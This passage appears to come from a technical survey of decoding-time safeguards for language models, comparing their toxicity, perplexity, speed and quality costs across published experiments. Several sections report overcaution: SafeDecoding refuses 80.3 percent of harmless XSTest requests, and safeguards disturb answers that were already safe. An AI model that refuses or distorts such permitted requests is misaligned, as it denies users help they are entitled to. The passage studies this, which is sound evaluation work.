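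Extra training raised perplexity by 23 percent, almost as much as DExperts did, and left toxicity probability nearly three times as high as with DExperts. Control models are therefore not alone in reducing fluency. Their specific drawback is the extra time and memory they need. The retrained model ran as fast as the original, while DExperts took about 3.3 times as long as GPT-2 alone, close to the factor of three expected from adding two controllers of the same size as the base model. DExperts also needed 11.5 gigabytes of memory instead of 4.5.

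GeDi ran as fast as GPT-2 alone in this comparison but about eight times slower in Dong and colleagues' tests, which suggests that differences in software and hardware can affect speed more than the controller's design does.

### Turning up the strength

Each row in the table above shows one setting, but most controllers have an adjustable strength. Troshin and colleagues varied it for RAD on GPT-2 Large and on LLaMA-2, a family of models from 2023. They scored the texts afresh, because Perspective API's scores change over time. These are the results for the full version of RAD with 20 candidates per step on GPT-2, and for the LLaMA-2 model with seven billion parameters:

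| Strength | GPT-2: toxicity probability | GPT-2: perplexity | LLaMA-2: toxicity probability | LLaMA-2: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 11.73 | 6.9% | 21.76 |
| 50 | 1.4% | 12.09 | 1.0% | 22.62 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 12.64 | 0.4% | 27.69 |
| 200 | 0.2% | 14.98 | 0.2% | 41.27 |
| 300 | 0.1% | 19.08 | 0.2% | 53.68 |

The GPT-2 perplexities are lower than in the earlier table partly because the system could choose only among the 20 most probable tokens, so the two sets aren't comparable. The LLaMA-2 perplexities come from a different scoring model.

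On GPT-2, raising the strength from 10 to 100 removed most of the remaining toxicity and increased perplexity by 8 percent. Going from 100 to 300 lowered toxicity by another 0.4 percentage points and increased perplexity by 51 percent. The curve for LLaMA-2 has the same shape but is steeper, with perplexity increases of 27 and 94 percent. A rule against toxicity therefore reduces fluency only slightly at moderate strength, like the ban on nonexistent functions, but much more at high strength, like the ban on a vowel. A single figure for a control model's effect on fluency is hard to interpret without the strength used.

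MAUVE worsened along with perplexity. It measures how statistically similar two collections of text are, with a value near 1 if they are alike. Between guided and unguided GPT-2 text, it was 0.96 at strength 10, 0.93 at 100 and 0.69 at 300, so the strongest setting produced noticeably different text.

In one example, the prompt describes a woman who received messages from her attacker, and breaks off at the start of one of them. At strength 10, the most toxic of the 25 continuations was a threat to kill, with a toxicity score of 0.86. At strength 300, the most toxic was a friendly remark about meeting in person, which scored 0.24. The remark is still fluent, but it is no longer a plausible message from an attacker, and neither the toxicity score nor perplexity measures that loss of plausibility.

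These last examples came from the low-rank version, which nearly matched the full version at moderate strength. At a strength of 100, its perplexity on GPT-2 was 12.67, compared with 12.64 for the full version, although its toxicity probability was higher, at 1.9 percent compared with 0.5 percent. At 300, its perplexity rose to 24.53, compared with 19.08. Most of RAD's extra computation was therefore avoidable for this task, except at settings that few people would want to use.

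### Can toxicity fall while fluency improves?

At a threshold of 30, UDDIA reduced GPT-2's toxicity probability from 52.0 to 18.9 percent and its perplexity from 25.45 to 22.64. Yang and colleagues believed it was the first method to make text both less toxic and more fluent. If so, making text safer would not have to lower its quality.

UDDIA uses PPLM's toxicity classifier but adjusts only the bias terms, which are constants that each layer of the network adds in its calculations. It first adjusts them in the upper half of the network's 36 layers. When the 20-token continuation is complete, the system calculates its perplexity. If this is above the threshold, the system writes another continuation with three fewer layers adjusted. It repeats this until a continuation passes. If none passes before there are no layers left to adjust, it keeps the most fluent attempt. Yang and colleagues call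 this procedure "redo".

Redo accounts for the improvement in fluency. In a smaller test with 1,000 prompts, perplexity was 22.40 with redo and 47.08 without it, while toxicity probability was about 4 percent in both cases. Steering made the text much less predictable, but discarding the least predictable attempts more than made up for it. The unguarded model was tested without redo, which would have lowered its perplexity too, so the steered model's advantage came from selection rather than steering. The selection also targeted almost the same measure as the final evaluation, since redo used perplexity from GPT-2 Large and the results used perplexity from the closely related GPT-2 XL.

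Three human annotators rated 200 samples from each system on a scale from 1 to 5. Average fluency was 3.86 for GPT-2, 3.77 for UDDIA and 3.71 for DExperts. The differences are small, and they don't show that UDDIA improves fluency. The annotators did rate UDDIA's text less toxic than GPT-2's, with average scores of 1.20 and 1.66.

Another test measured how well each system predicted existing Wikipedia articles. Redo plays no part here, because the system isn't writing anything to discard. GPT-2 Large had a perplexity of 22.79, UDDIA 1,580 and DExperts 45,707. These values show how far UDDIA and DExperts move the base model from ordinary prose. Yang and colleagues attribute the shift largely to controllers trained on a narrow kind of text, such as online comments. The values don't mean that the systems write gibberish, because perplexity on a fixed text rises sharply if steering makes even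 some of its words nearly impossible, whereas a system writing its own text can use other words.

UDDIA's fluency also came with slower generation. At 0.70 seconds per token, it was about 23 times slower than GPT-2 alone. Reducing toxicity further made its text less fluent. Relaxing the threshold from 30 to 40 lowered toxicity probability from 18.9 to 17.2 percent but raised perplexity from 22.64 to 26.92.

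UDDIA shows that lower toxicity doesn't always mean higher perplexity. There is no theoretical reason to expect that it would, because an ideal safeguard keeps acceptable texts in their original proportions, and perplexity would fall if the toxic texts were the less predictable ones. A variant of UDDIA that also reduces gender bias lowered toxicity probability further, to 6.5 percent, with almost the same perplexity, 22.76. But the experiments don't show that steering improves writing, or that it can reduce toxicity without making text less fluent, generation slower, or both.

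Detoxification can also reduce quality unevenly across dialects. Yang and colleagues compared 2,019 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt in standard American English and one in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). DExperts raised perplexity from 26.63 to 33.78 on the standard prompts and from 60.22 to 73.09 on the AAVE prompts. UDDIA lowered the AAVE figure to 28.22, but some of that fall may come from continuations that abandon the dialect, because a threshold based on GPT-2's predictions favours text to which GPT-2 assigns high probability.

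### DExperts in 2026

In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (May 2026), Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar repeated the DExperts experiment with GPT-2 Small, generating one continuation per prompt instead of 25. The share of continuations that scored at least 0.5 for toxicity was 4.2 percent without a safeguard and zero with DExperts.

They said that quality remained acceptable but had little evidence for this, since they did not measure perplexity or ask readers to rate the text. Their settings suggest some loss of quality. The output was repetitive at the initial strength of 2.0, so they reduced the strength to 1.5 and added a penalty for repeating tokens.

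Average generation time rose from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds. Two controllers of the same size as the base model should roughly triple the computation, as they did in the original experiments, so most of this tenfold slowdown probably comes from the implementation. Surana and colleagues mention that they had trouble fitting three models into limited graphics memory. A simple installation can be this slow, but the figure is too high as an estimate for the method itself.

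Surana and colleagues also tried prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of 274,000 machine-written statements that express prejudice against minority groups without using slurs. On these prompts, 98.5 percent of DExperts' continuations scored below 0.5, compared with 100 percent on the ordinary prompts. They regard this as a gap in robustness, which is plausible because the anti-expert was trained on openly abusive comments, few of which contain politely worded stereotypes. But they did not run GPT-2 on these prompts without a safeguard, so we can't tell how much DExperts helped. Perspective API can also miss implicit hate, so the true failure rate may be higher than 1.5 percent.

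Generation took longer on the ToxiGen prompts, at 3.2 seconds, and nearly all of the increase is explained by length. Continuations could run to 30 tokens here instead of 20, and at the earlier speed 30 tokens would take 3.0 seconds. The paper interprets the increase as the system working harder on difficult cases, but DExperts does the same calculations for every token, however difficult the prompt.

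### TIDE and newer models

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, compared older controllers with TIDE, a method that has no control model. TIDE changes the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model. It generates a continuation and scores its toxicity. It then makes several copies of the embeddings, adds small random changes to each, and generates and scores a continuation from every copy. TIDE weights each random change by how much it raised or lowered the score, and the weighted average estimates the direction in which toxicity increases. It then moves the embeddings a step in the opposite direction and repeats the process until the score falls below 0.5. The altered embeddings still correspond to the original words, so the visible prompt stays the same. TIDE needs no new training, but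 it relies on an existing toxicity classifier.

They used 1,199 especially provocative prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* and generated three continuations for each at a temperature of 0.1. Besides GPT-2 Large, they tested newer models, including Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model from 2025. They ran DExperts and GeDi only on GPT-2, because both depend on components built for it.

| Method | GPT-2 Large: maximum toxicity | GPT-2 Large: perplexity | Qwen3-4B: maximum toxicity | Qwen3-4B: perplexity |
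|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.591 | 4.13 | 0.341 | 4.28 |
| DExperts | 0.527 | 4.18 | – | – |
| GeDi | 0.297 | 7.46 | – | – |
| RAD, strength 50 | 0.209 | 5.50 | 0.174 | 5.18 |
| RAD, strength 100 | 0.134 | 7.21 | 0.129 | 7.06 |
| RAD, strength 300 | 0.070 | 19.46 | 0.084 | 22.40 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 5.53 | 0.144 | 4.20 |

DExperts beat GeDi on toxicity in the original comparison, but here it did far worse than GeDi and hardly improved on GPT-2 alone. The low temperature may be part of the reason. At 0.1, generation is almost greedy, so a controller makes little difference unless it changes which token is most probable. The prompts were also harder. The ranking in the 2021 table does not hold for every setting. RAD's trade-off was more stable, and its curve on Qwen3-4B was much like its curve on GPT-2.

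TIDE reduced toxicity on Qwen3-4B without raising perplexity, and only 0.3 percent of prompts had a continuation with a toxicity score above 0.5, compared with 29.5 percent for the unguarded model. The second result overstates TIDE's advantage, because TIDE keeps adjusting the prompt until the same classifier gives a score below 0.5. Saglam and Kalogerias therefore scored the texts again with Detoxify, a different classifier, and compared TIDE with RAD at the strength that brought RAD's perplexity closest to TIDE's. TIDE's maximum toxicity was much lower than RAD's on Qwen3-4B (0.091 against 0.237) but only slightly lower on GPT-2 Large (0.114 against 0.121).

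TIDE was again slower, taking 2.9 seconds per prompt on Qwen3-4B, compared with 1.2 for RAD, and 4.4 seconds on GPT-2 Large, compared with 0.6. At a temperature of 1.0, a single continuation is unreliable because of random variation, so TIDE averages eight for each version of the prompt. With eight altered copies and the current version, each adjustment requires 72 continuations. TIDE left no toxicity scores above 0.5 in this setting, but perplexity rose from 7.66 to 13.98 on GPT-2 Large, and only from 7.59 to 7.87 on Qwen3-4B.

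Saglam and Kalogerias also used BOLD, a set of 23,679 sentence openings that rarely lead to toxic text. On these prompts, Qwen3-4B had a maximum toxicity of 0.031 without any safeguard, so there was almost no toxicity to remove. RAD still raised perplexity from 3.35 to 3.64 at strength 100 and to 6.24 at strength 300. TIDE stopped after one adjustment, and perplexity stayed at 3.35.

This is the closest any of the experiments comes to a modern chatbot, which has already learned to avoid toxic language and mostly answers harmless questions. Saglam and Kalogerias chose models without safety training because those are more likely to produce toxic text. A controller on a chat model would have less toxicity to remove but could still alter ordinary answers. A 9 percent rise in perplexity over 20 tokens may be too small for a reader to notice, but it is a poor guide to the effect on a long answer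 or a chain of reasoning, where one changed word can alter everything that follows.

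## Experiments with safeguards that reject or redirect text only when needed

RAD raised perplexity even on prompts where there was almost no toxicity to remove. Selective intervention should avoid this because it changes the text only when a check fails. How well it works depends on how often the checker is wrong and what the system does after a failed check.

### How LLMSafeGuard works

Dong and colleagues proposed LLMSafeGuard to address their objections to control models. It needs no training and uses a list of examples of forbidden text, such as toxic comments or the paragraphs of a book. An off-the-shelf model called Sentence-BERT turns each example, and each unfinished text that beam search is considering, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction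 and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. It rejects any unfinished text whose similarity to any example is above 0.3.

When LLMSafeGuard rejects a candidate, it takes the next most probable one, continuing until it has twice as many acceptable candidates as the beam width. Candidates that pass keep their original probabilities, so LLMSafeGuard is closer to a filter than to the product rule. Sometimes every candidate fails because the text has already gone too far in a bad direction. The system then rolls back to the point of the previous check and tries again.

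Checking after every token would be slow and often pointless. When Dong and colleagues did so in their toxicity test, the share of rejected candidates fell from 42 percent at the first token to 5 percent after 25 tokens. They therefore let the similarity decide how long to wait:

steps until the next check = 2^(λ × (0.3 − similarity)), rounded up

The setting λ controls how quickly the gaps between checks grow, and the experiments use λ = 200. At a similarity of 0.29, the exponent is 2 and the next check comes in 4 steps. At 0.28 it comes in 16 steps, and at 0.27 in 64. Outputs in the toxicity test are 50 tokens long, so if the text is 0.03 below the threshold at any check, the system never checks the rest of it.

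The printed formula uses the lowest similarity between any candidate and any example. That would end the checking almost immediately, because some comments in a large collection of toxic comments will have almost nothing in common with the text. But the system checked 19.4 of the 50 steps on average, so it presumably used something like each candidate's closest match.

### LLMSafeGuard on toxic text

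The toxicity test used GPT-2 Medium and 284 prompts that the dataset labels as challenging, without those that already scored above 0.5 for toxicity. For each prompt, the model wrote 20 continuations of up to 50 tokens with beam search. Dong and colleagues ran everything five times and averaged the results:

| Method | Toxicity score | Perplexity | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.788 | 5.60 | 0.120 |
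| Instruction to be non-toxic | 0.785 | 6.87 | 0.141 |
| ContrastivePrefix | 0.176 | 100.18 | 0.144 |
| CriticControl | 0.428 | 69.30 | 0.918 |
| GeDi | 0.393 | 28.96 | 0.982 |
| LLMSafeGuard | 0.124 | 7.85 | 0.510 |

LLMSafeGuard has the lowest toxicity score. Its perplexity is far below that of the two control models, GeDi and CriticControl, and it takes about half as long as they do. But it is more than four times slower than GPT-2 alone, and it raises perplexity by 40 percent, which is a lot for text that Dong and colleagues describe as comparable to natural output. DExperts, which adjusts every token, raised perplexity by 27 percent in its own test. The two tests are too different to rank the methods, but a selective safeguard doesn't automatically harm text quality less.

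Some of the comparisons in the table are weaker than they look. ContrastivePrefix trains a short set of numbers, called a prefix, that goes in front of the text and steers the base model without changing its weights. Dong and colleagues couldn't find its code, so they copied the figures from its paper. Its perplexity of 100.18 was measured in another team's set-up, so it is a poor guide to how its text would have scored in theirs. The main result, a toxicity score about 30 percent below the best competitor, also relies on the copied figures, because that competitor is ContrastivePrefix. Dong and colleagues did run GeDi themselves, and the reduction compared with it is 68 percent.

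The experiments used the public code for GeDi and CriticControl. Beam search produces low-perplexity text regardless of the safeguard, so if either program used sampling, part of the perplexity gap comes from the decoding procedure.

Every prompt in this test was chosen to provoke toxic text, so the test can't measure how often LLMSafeGuard rejects harmless candidates in ordinary use. Leaving harmless text alone is the main reason to prefer LLMSafeGuard, but its similarity threshold of 0.3 may be low enough to reject some harmless candidates, since two texts can score 0.3 just because they share a subject.

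Raising the threshold makes the text more fluent but also more toxic. At 0.4, perplexity falls to 6.56 and the toxicity score rises to 0.282. At 0.5, perplexity is 5.75, almost that of GPT-2 alone, and the toxicity score is 0.526. Runs with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2 produced no results because the system rejected nearly every candidate and never stopped searching.

### What the timing rule adds

Dong and colleagues also compared their timing rule with fixed schedules, using the same validator each time. The last column counts individual validations, and one step can need several if the system has to replace rejected candidates.

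| When the system checks | Toxicity score | Perplexity | Seconds | Validations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 0.106 | 8.12 | 0.722 | 187 |
| Every fifth token | 0.132 | 7.79 | 0.520 | 169 |
| Tokens 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on | 0.163 | 7.98 | 0.505 | 159 |
| By the timing rule | 0.124 | 7.85 | 0.510 | 145 |

The rule takes 29 percent less time than checking every token, but it barely changes fluency. Even with a check at every token, perplexity is 8.12, less than a third of GeDi's. This counts against one of Dong and colleagues' objections to control models, that intervening at every step lowers the quality of the writing. In their results, the kind of intervention matters much more than how often the system checks the text. Unlike the product rule, a filter that checks every token changes nothing as long as the candidates pass.

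Checking even less often doesn't help either. As λ rose from 100 to 500, the toxicity score went from 0.117 to 0.169 and perplexity rose slightly from 7.78 to 8.22, while the time stayed between 0.51 and 0.54 seconds and the number of validations between 145 and 167. This is probably because text left unchecked for longer is more likely to go wrong, and replacing candidates and rolling back then uses up the time saved.

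### LLMSafeGuard on copied text

For the copyright test, Dong and colleagues used LLaMA-13b, a 2023 model, and 100 paragraphs from popular books. They gave the model the title and the first 50 tokens of each paragraph and asked it to continue for up to 200 tokens. The list of forbidden examples contained paragraphs from every book in the collection, including the paragraphs the model had to continue.

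| Method | Overlap in tokens | Perplexity | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 11.09 | 2.31 | 17.6 |
| Instruction not to plagiarize | 10.08 | 2.67 | 17.9 |
| LLMSafeGuard | 4.03 | 3.95 | 26.3 |

The paper reports a 56.2 percent reduction in overlap, but the fall from 11.09 to 4.03 is 64 percent. The reduction is 60 percent when compared with the run that used an instruction, so the reported figure understates the result in both comparisons.

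Dong and colleagues call their overlap measure the longest common subsequence, which allows gaps, but it is probably the longest unbroken run of copied tokens. In one of their examples, the guarded model's continuation of a Harry Potter passage has a reported overlap of 6 tokens. The continuation opens with six tokens copied from the book, then uses "you", "house", "will be", "your" and "Hogwarts" in the same order as the original. A measure that allows gaps would count those words too. The longest unbroken run is a reasonable measure of verbatim copying, but a text could have a low overlap by this measure and still follow the original closely.

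Perplexity rose by 71 percent, which Dong and colleagues call a slight increase. Part of the rise is a good sign, because memorised passages are extremely predictable to a model and perplexity should go up when it stops copying them. The figures can't separate this part from any real loss of fluency, and no one rated the texts. Generation also took 49 percent longer.

The timing rule seems to help more here than in the toxicity test. Checking every token gave an overlap of 3.54, a perplexity of 5.61 and a time of 34.5 seconds. The rule lowered both perplexity and time but gave slightly less protection. However, perplexity varied between 3.95 and 5.06 with no clear pattern as λ changed, and the chosen setting, λ = 200, had the lowest value, so some of the apparent gain may be luck.

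The method works less well when its list of examples is incomplete. Using only half the examples raised the toxicity score modestly, from 0.124 to 0.149, and raised the overlap with book text from 4.03 to 6.67. Dong and colleagues suggest that toxicity rose less because many toxic comments resemble one another, while the paragraphs of a book do not. To protect against copying, an operator would therefore need the full text of every protected work.

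Both base models are small and old, and neither test involved a conversation, so evidence on chat models must come from other systems.

### Contrastive decoding and answers that were already safe

*CARE*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Alibaba's Qwen team and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, begins with a direct measurement of what happens when a safeguard acts on everything. The safeguard was contrastive decoding, which subtracts one model's logits from another's:

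new logit = expert logit − α × amateur logit

The expert was the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The amateur was a version of it without safety training, instructed to obey every request. The method makes tokens that the amateur strongly favours less likely. As α went from 0 to 1, the share of harmful answers fell from 12.28 to 6.55 percent. GPT-4o scored quality by comparing each answer with one of its own, and a score of 50 means the two are equally good. For answers that had been safe without intervention, the score fell from 64.5 to nearly zero.

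The formula explains much of that collapse. The two models are nearly the same, so they give most words similar logits. If both give a suitable word a logit of 8 and an absurd one a logit of 0, the expert alone makes the suitable word almost 3,000 times as likely as the absurd one. At α = 0.5 the ratio drops to about 55, and at α = 1 both logits are 0 after the subtraction, so the two words are equally likely. The subtraction removes the expert's general language ability along with the harmful tendencies. DExperts avoids this because it subtracts one controller from another, not from the base model.

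In *SAFEINFER*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues show that a safeguard can act on every token of a chat model and do far less damage. They steer the model's activations and also use a second model, which they trained on about 100 harmful questions and answers. For each token, they take the higher of the two models' probabilities and subtract most of this combined distribution from the chat model's own. The method has no detection step, so harmless requests go through the same procedure as harmful ones.

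Llama-2-7B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 46.90 to 46.47, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 22.29 to 22.07. Banerjee and colleagues also used XSTest, which consists largely of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The rate of needless refusals rose from 17.8 to 20.1 percent on Llama-2 and stayed at 5.2 percent on Mistral-7B.

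Another method in the same comparison, SafeDecoding, raises the probability of tokens that begin a safety warning. Its MMLU and GSM8K scores were also close to the original model's, at 45.70 and 21.98, but it refused 80.3 percent of the time on XSTest. A safeguard can therefore make a model much less useful while barely changing its knowledge and mathematics scores, so the refusal rates are better evidence for SafeInfer than those scores are.

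Banerjee and colleagues report no timings. Their second model has the same architecture as the first, so running both at every step should roughly double the computation.

### CARE: rollback and self-criticism

*CARE* proposes a system that delays showing text to the user so that it can withdraw part of it. The system holds the most recent tokens, 40 in the main experiments, in a buffer. After every 20 new tokens, a guard model checks the whole answer so far. If it finds a problem, the system deletes the tokens in the buffer, returns the model to its state before them and writes a replacement. It tries up to five times. If the last attempt also fails, the system continues anyway, so a harmful answer can still reach the user.

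The researchers tested several ways of writing the replacement. The simplest is to sample again with the same settings. Another is to apply contrastive decoding only to the buffer. Their own method, introspection, gives the model its unfinished answer and instructs it to criticise that answer, starting with an apology. The criticism goes into the new buffer, and the model continues from there.

| Safeguard | Harmful answers | Quality score | Average wait in tokens |
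|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.28% | – | – |
| Contrastive decoding on every token | 6.55% | 0.01 | – |
| Rollback, then ordinary sampling | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66.15 |
| Rollback, then contrastive decoding | 4.57% | 49.63 | 57.71 |
| Rollback, then introspection | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57.06 |

The two rows for contrastive decoding, both at α = 1, are the clearest evidence in these experiments that intervening selectively can preserve quality. Using contrastive decoding only after a failed check raised the quality score from almost nothing to 49.63 and also reduced the share of harmful answers. Selective use helped less with ARGS, which does less damage to quality in the first place. ARGS adds the guard model's safety score to the logits of the ten most probable tokens. At its highest strength, selective use raised quality from 53.12 to 56.20.

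Ordinary sampling after a rollback removed less than a fifth of the harmful answers. The guard model had detected the harmful text, but the base model restarted from nearly the same point and tended to produce harmful text again. Detection is therefore of limited use without a way to steer the model toward a different continuation. Both parts of the introspection prompt helped do this. The share of harmful answers fell to 6.09 percent with only the opening apology, 5.79 percent with only the instruction to reflect, and 4.53 percent with both.

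The safety figures are probably too favourable, because the system's guard model was also used to judge whether the final answers were harmful. Any kind of harm that the model can't detect would go unnoticed both when the system runs and when its answers are evaluated.

The paper's own examples show that users can notice the correction, although it describes the correction as invisible to them. In one example, someone asks how to make a walkway slippery. The answer begins with water, breaks off mid-sentence, apologises for what it has just said and then explains how to make walkways less slippery. In another, the answer interrupts itself with three apologies. Users still see these apologies even if the text that prompted them has disappeared. Only flagged answers lose fluency in this way, so an average quality score barely reflects the loss.

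*CARE* measures waiting as the buffer size multiplied by one plus the number of retries. With a 40-token buffer, the average wait of 57.06 tokens means 0.43 retries per answer. Users wait for the first 40 tokens even when nothing is wrong, which delays the start of every answer by 0.8 seconds at 50 tokens per second.

A larger buffer improved safety more than extra retries. With small buffers and many retries, the share of harmful answers stopped falling at about 4.5 percent. With larger buffers it fell to about 1 percent, but the average wait was 120 tokens and there was some further loss of quality. The largest buffer was 60 tokens, so by the paper's formula the average answer at that setting went through one retry, which means the system was no longer very selective about when it rewrote text.

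The measure also leaves out the time the guard model takes, which may be considerable. The guard has 13 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as the model it supervises. If it reads a 400-token answer from the beginning every 20 tokens, it processes about 4,200 tokens. It can read tokens in parallel, which is much faster than writing them, and storing intermediate results would avoid most of the repetition, but the computation is still substantial.

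A variant that uses less computation stops checking after the first rollback and keeps the intervention on until the end of the answer. With contrastive decoding at full strength, it reduced the average wait to 39.9 tokens and harmful answers to 3.54 percent, but the quality score fell to 45.41. Even a very damaging intervention did limited harm to average quality, because most answers never triggered it.

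### SafeNudge and the cost of checking harmless answers

*SAFENUDGE* (Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich, 2025) redirects an answer without deleting much of it. When a classifier's score passes a threshold, the system inserts a hidden instruction to make the response safe, repeats the last few tokens so the text still joins up, and lets the model continue. It does this at most once per answer, then switches the classifier off.

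The experiments used two classifiers. One is a small network that reads the base model's activations, which take almost no extra compute to obtain. The other is WildGuard, a separate language model trained to recognise unsafe text. For comparison, the experiments included a version of FUDGE adapted to set the probability of any token judged unsafe to zero. They also included self-reflection, in which the model reviews its finished answer and may replace it with a refusal. The base model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the ordinary tasks came from IFEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions.

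| Safeguard | Perplexity, harmful requests | Seconds per token, harmful requests | Perplexity, ordinary tasks | Seconds per token, ordinary tasks | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 0.226 | 10.5 | 0.264 | 60.8% |
| Token filter | 20.2 | 0.647 | 11.1 | 0.722 | 56.2% |
| Self-reflection | 17.2 | 4.608 | 12.8 | 1.755 | 48.5% |
| SafeNudge, small classifier | 6.6 | 0.295 | 14.5 | 0.306 | 55.0% |
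| SafeNudge, WildGuard | 6.1 | 0.243 | 13.2 | 0.929 | 55.8% |

On harmful requests, SafeNudge roughly halved the share of unsafe answers with little effect on perplexity or speed. Fonseca and colleagues present this as their main result, but results on ordinary tasks are a better guide to everyday use. On those tasks, perplexity rose by 38 percent with the small classifier and 25 percent with WildGuard, compared with 6 percent for the token filter, which had badly distorted answers to harmful requests.

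On 260 instruction-following tasks, scores fell by 5 to 6 percentage points with SafeNudge and by 4.6 points with the filter. The differences between these safeguards amount to only one to three tasks and mean little. The shared decline of 12 to 15 tasks matters more. Hardly any of the unguarded model's answers to these tasks were unsafe, so most of what the safeguards changed must have been harmless. A selective method with a faulty detector damages ordinary answers much as an always-on method does, but mainly the ones it wrongly flags.

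WildGuard added only 8 percent to the time per token on harmful requests, because it usually flagged unsafe text early and then switched off. On ordinary tasks it rarely flagged anything, so it kept checking after every token, and generation took three and a half times as long as without a safeguard. The small classifier added only 16 percent on the same tasks, but according to Fonseca and colleagues, such classifiers are worse at recognising unsafe text unlike their training examples. Checking every tenth token would also reduce the delay, but the researchers did not test that.

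Self-reflection looks extremely slow partly because the table reports time per token. When the model writes a full answer and then replaces it with a short refusal, the total time is divided among the refusal's few tokens.

### A limit on needless interventions

In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) designed a filter that, unlike CARE and SafeNudge, comes with a guarantee about how many harmless answers it will disturb. After each token, a classifier estimates the probability that the answer will be safe if the base model finishes it. The system rules out every next token for which this probability is below a threshold and keeps the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. They proved that, of all distributions that avoid the ruled-out tokens, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model.

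Suppose that the estimates are exactly right, that 900 of every 1,000 answers would be safe without a safeguard, and that the threshold is 0.2. An answer whose value drops below 0.2 has less than a one-in-five chance of ending safely. Among all the answers that ever drop this low, there must therefore be at least four unsafe ones for each safe one. Only 100 answers are unsafe, so the filter can disturb at most 25 safe ones, or 2.8 percent of the 900. In general, if the base model is safe with probability p and the threshold is c, the share of safe answers that the filter disturbs is at most

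c / (1 − c) × (1 − p) / p

In this example, the limit is 11 percent at a threshold of 0.5 and 44 percent at 0.8. It doesn't depend on the length of the answer. Independent mistakes would add up over a long answer, but accurate estimates can't all keep dipping on texts that end well.

Estimates are inexact in practice, so Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold by experiment. They took about 1,000 answers from the base model, kept the safe ones and recorded the lowest value each reached. They then chose the highest threshold that would interfere with no more than a chosen share of these safe answers. This works with any classifier, as long as new requests resemble those in the sample. A poor classifier forces the threshold down, so it lets more unsafe answers through rather than interfering with more safe ones.

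The experiments used three chat models with up to eight billion parameters. Every competing method received scores from the same classifier, which makes this the fairest test of selectivity so far. One of these methods, controlled decoding, applies the product rule to every token. On answers that were safe without intervention, the always-on methods reduced helpfulness and changed the base model's wording more, while the filter caused no significant decline. Over all answers, the filter stayed much closer to the base model, but its balance of safety and helpfulness was only similar to that of the other methods or somewhat better. On one of the three datasets, it had no advantage.

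These are the results for HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations released by Anthropic, on which 84 percent of the unguarded model's answers were harmless:

| Safe answers the filter may disturb | All answers left unchanged | Harmless | Helpful | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 68.9 |
| 25% | 64% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 65.4 |
| 45% | 44% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 61.7 |
| 65% | 31% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 57.4 |
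| 85% | 13% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 44.7 |

At the gentlest setting, the filter changed about 17 percent of answers but made the model no safer, even though it found most of the unsafe ones. Safe answers that were changed can have made up only about 4 percent of all answers, since the measured rate of needless intervention stayed close to its limit. The other 13 percent or so must have come from the 16 percent that were unsafe. Changing them didn't help because a low threshold rules out only the very worst tokens, and what the model wrote instead was usually unsafe too. CARE had the same difficulty when it sampled again after a rollback.

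Stricter settings improved safety but made the filter less selective. At the setting where 93.5 percent of answers were harmless, the filter had changed 56 percent of all answers, although only 16 percent needed it. At least 40 of every 56 changes were therefore to answers that were already safe. Most of these answers may have remained just as good, because different wording is not necessarily worse. The fall in helpfulness is also hard to interpret, because the judge counted complying with a harmful request as helpful, so a successful safeguard would inevitably lower the score somewhat.

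The filter sometimes made a safe answer unsafe, and Einbinder and colleagues print three examples of this. In another example, the model was about to give advice to an aspiring jewel thief, and the filter turned the answer into tips on appraising and collecting jewelry. That answer is safe and fluent, but it ignores the question, and a plain refusal might have served the user better.

The extra time comes mainly from retries. The classifier uses the base model's own activations, so checking a token that passes takes little extra time. If a token fails, the system draws up to 39 more and uses the first that passes, or the best candidate if none does. Speed fell by 35 percent from the gentlest setting to the strictest, where about 68 percent of answers reached at least one point at which all 40 candidates failed. The limit on retries prevents the endless search that occurred in LLMSafeGuard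 when its threshold was too strict.

Selective intervention still required training. For each dataset, the classifier was trained on 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 sampled answers each, for a total of at least 80,000 answers. It works only with the model whose activations it reads. Llama-3.1-8B both labelled those answers as safe or unsafe and evaluated the final results, so the classifier was trained and tested against the same standard. The team's own labels matched Llama's in 256 of 280 cases.

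## Experiments that steer the model's internal activations

Activation steering changes the base model's activations, whereas Einbinder and colleagues' filter only uses them to evaluate the text. Steering needs no second language model and no retries, so it adds very little computation, but it can still ruin a model's writing.

### How steering works

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers. Steering assumes that a concept such as toxicity corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, so that moving along the direction makes the concept stronger or weaker in the output. The basic operation is an addition:

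new activation = old activation + α × v

Here v is the direction and α is the strength. To find v, researchers often run toxic and harmless versions of the same texts through the model, then subtract the average activation for the toxic versions from the average for the harmless ones. If the averages were (4, 2) for toxic text and (1, 3) for harmless text, v would be (−3, 1). With α = 0.5, adding αv would change an activation of (5, 2) to (3.5, 2.5).

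PPLM computes a new change to the activations at every token, while steering usually reuses a direction that developers calculate once. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers, each with 20 attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens and output 64 numbers each. Steering all the heads takes 46,080 additions per token, compared with the roughly 774 million multiplications the model already does, about one for each parameter. The number of additions doesn't depend on the steering strength, α, so raising α doesn't slow the model down.

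### What happens as the strength rises

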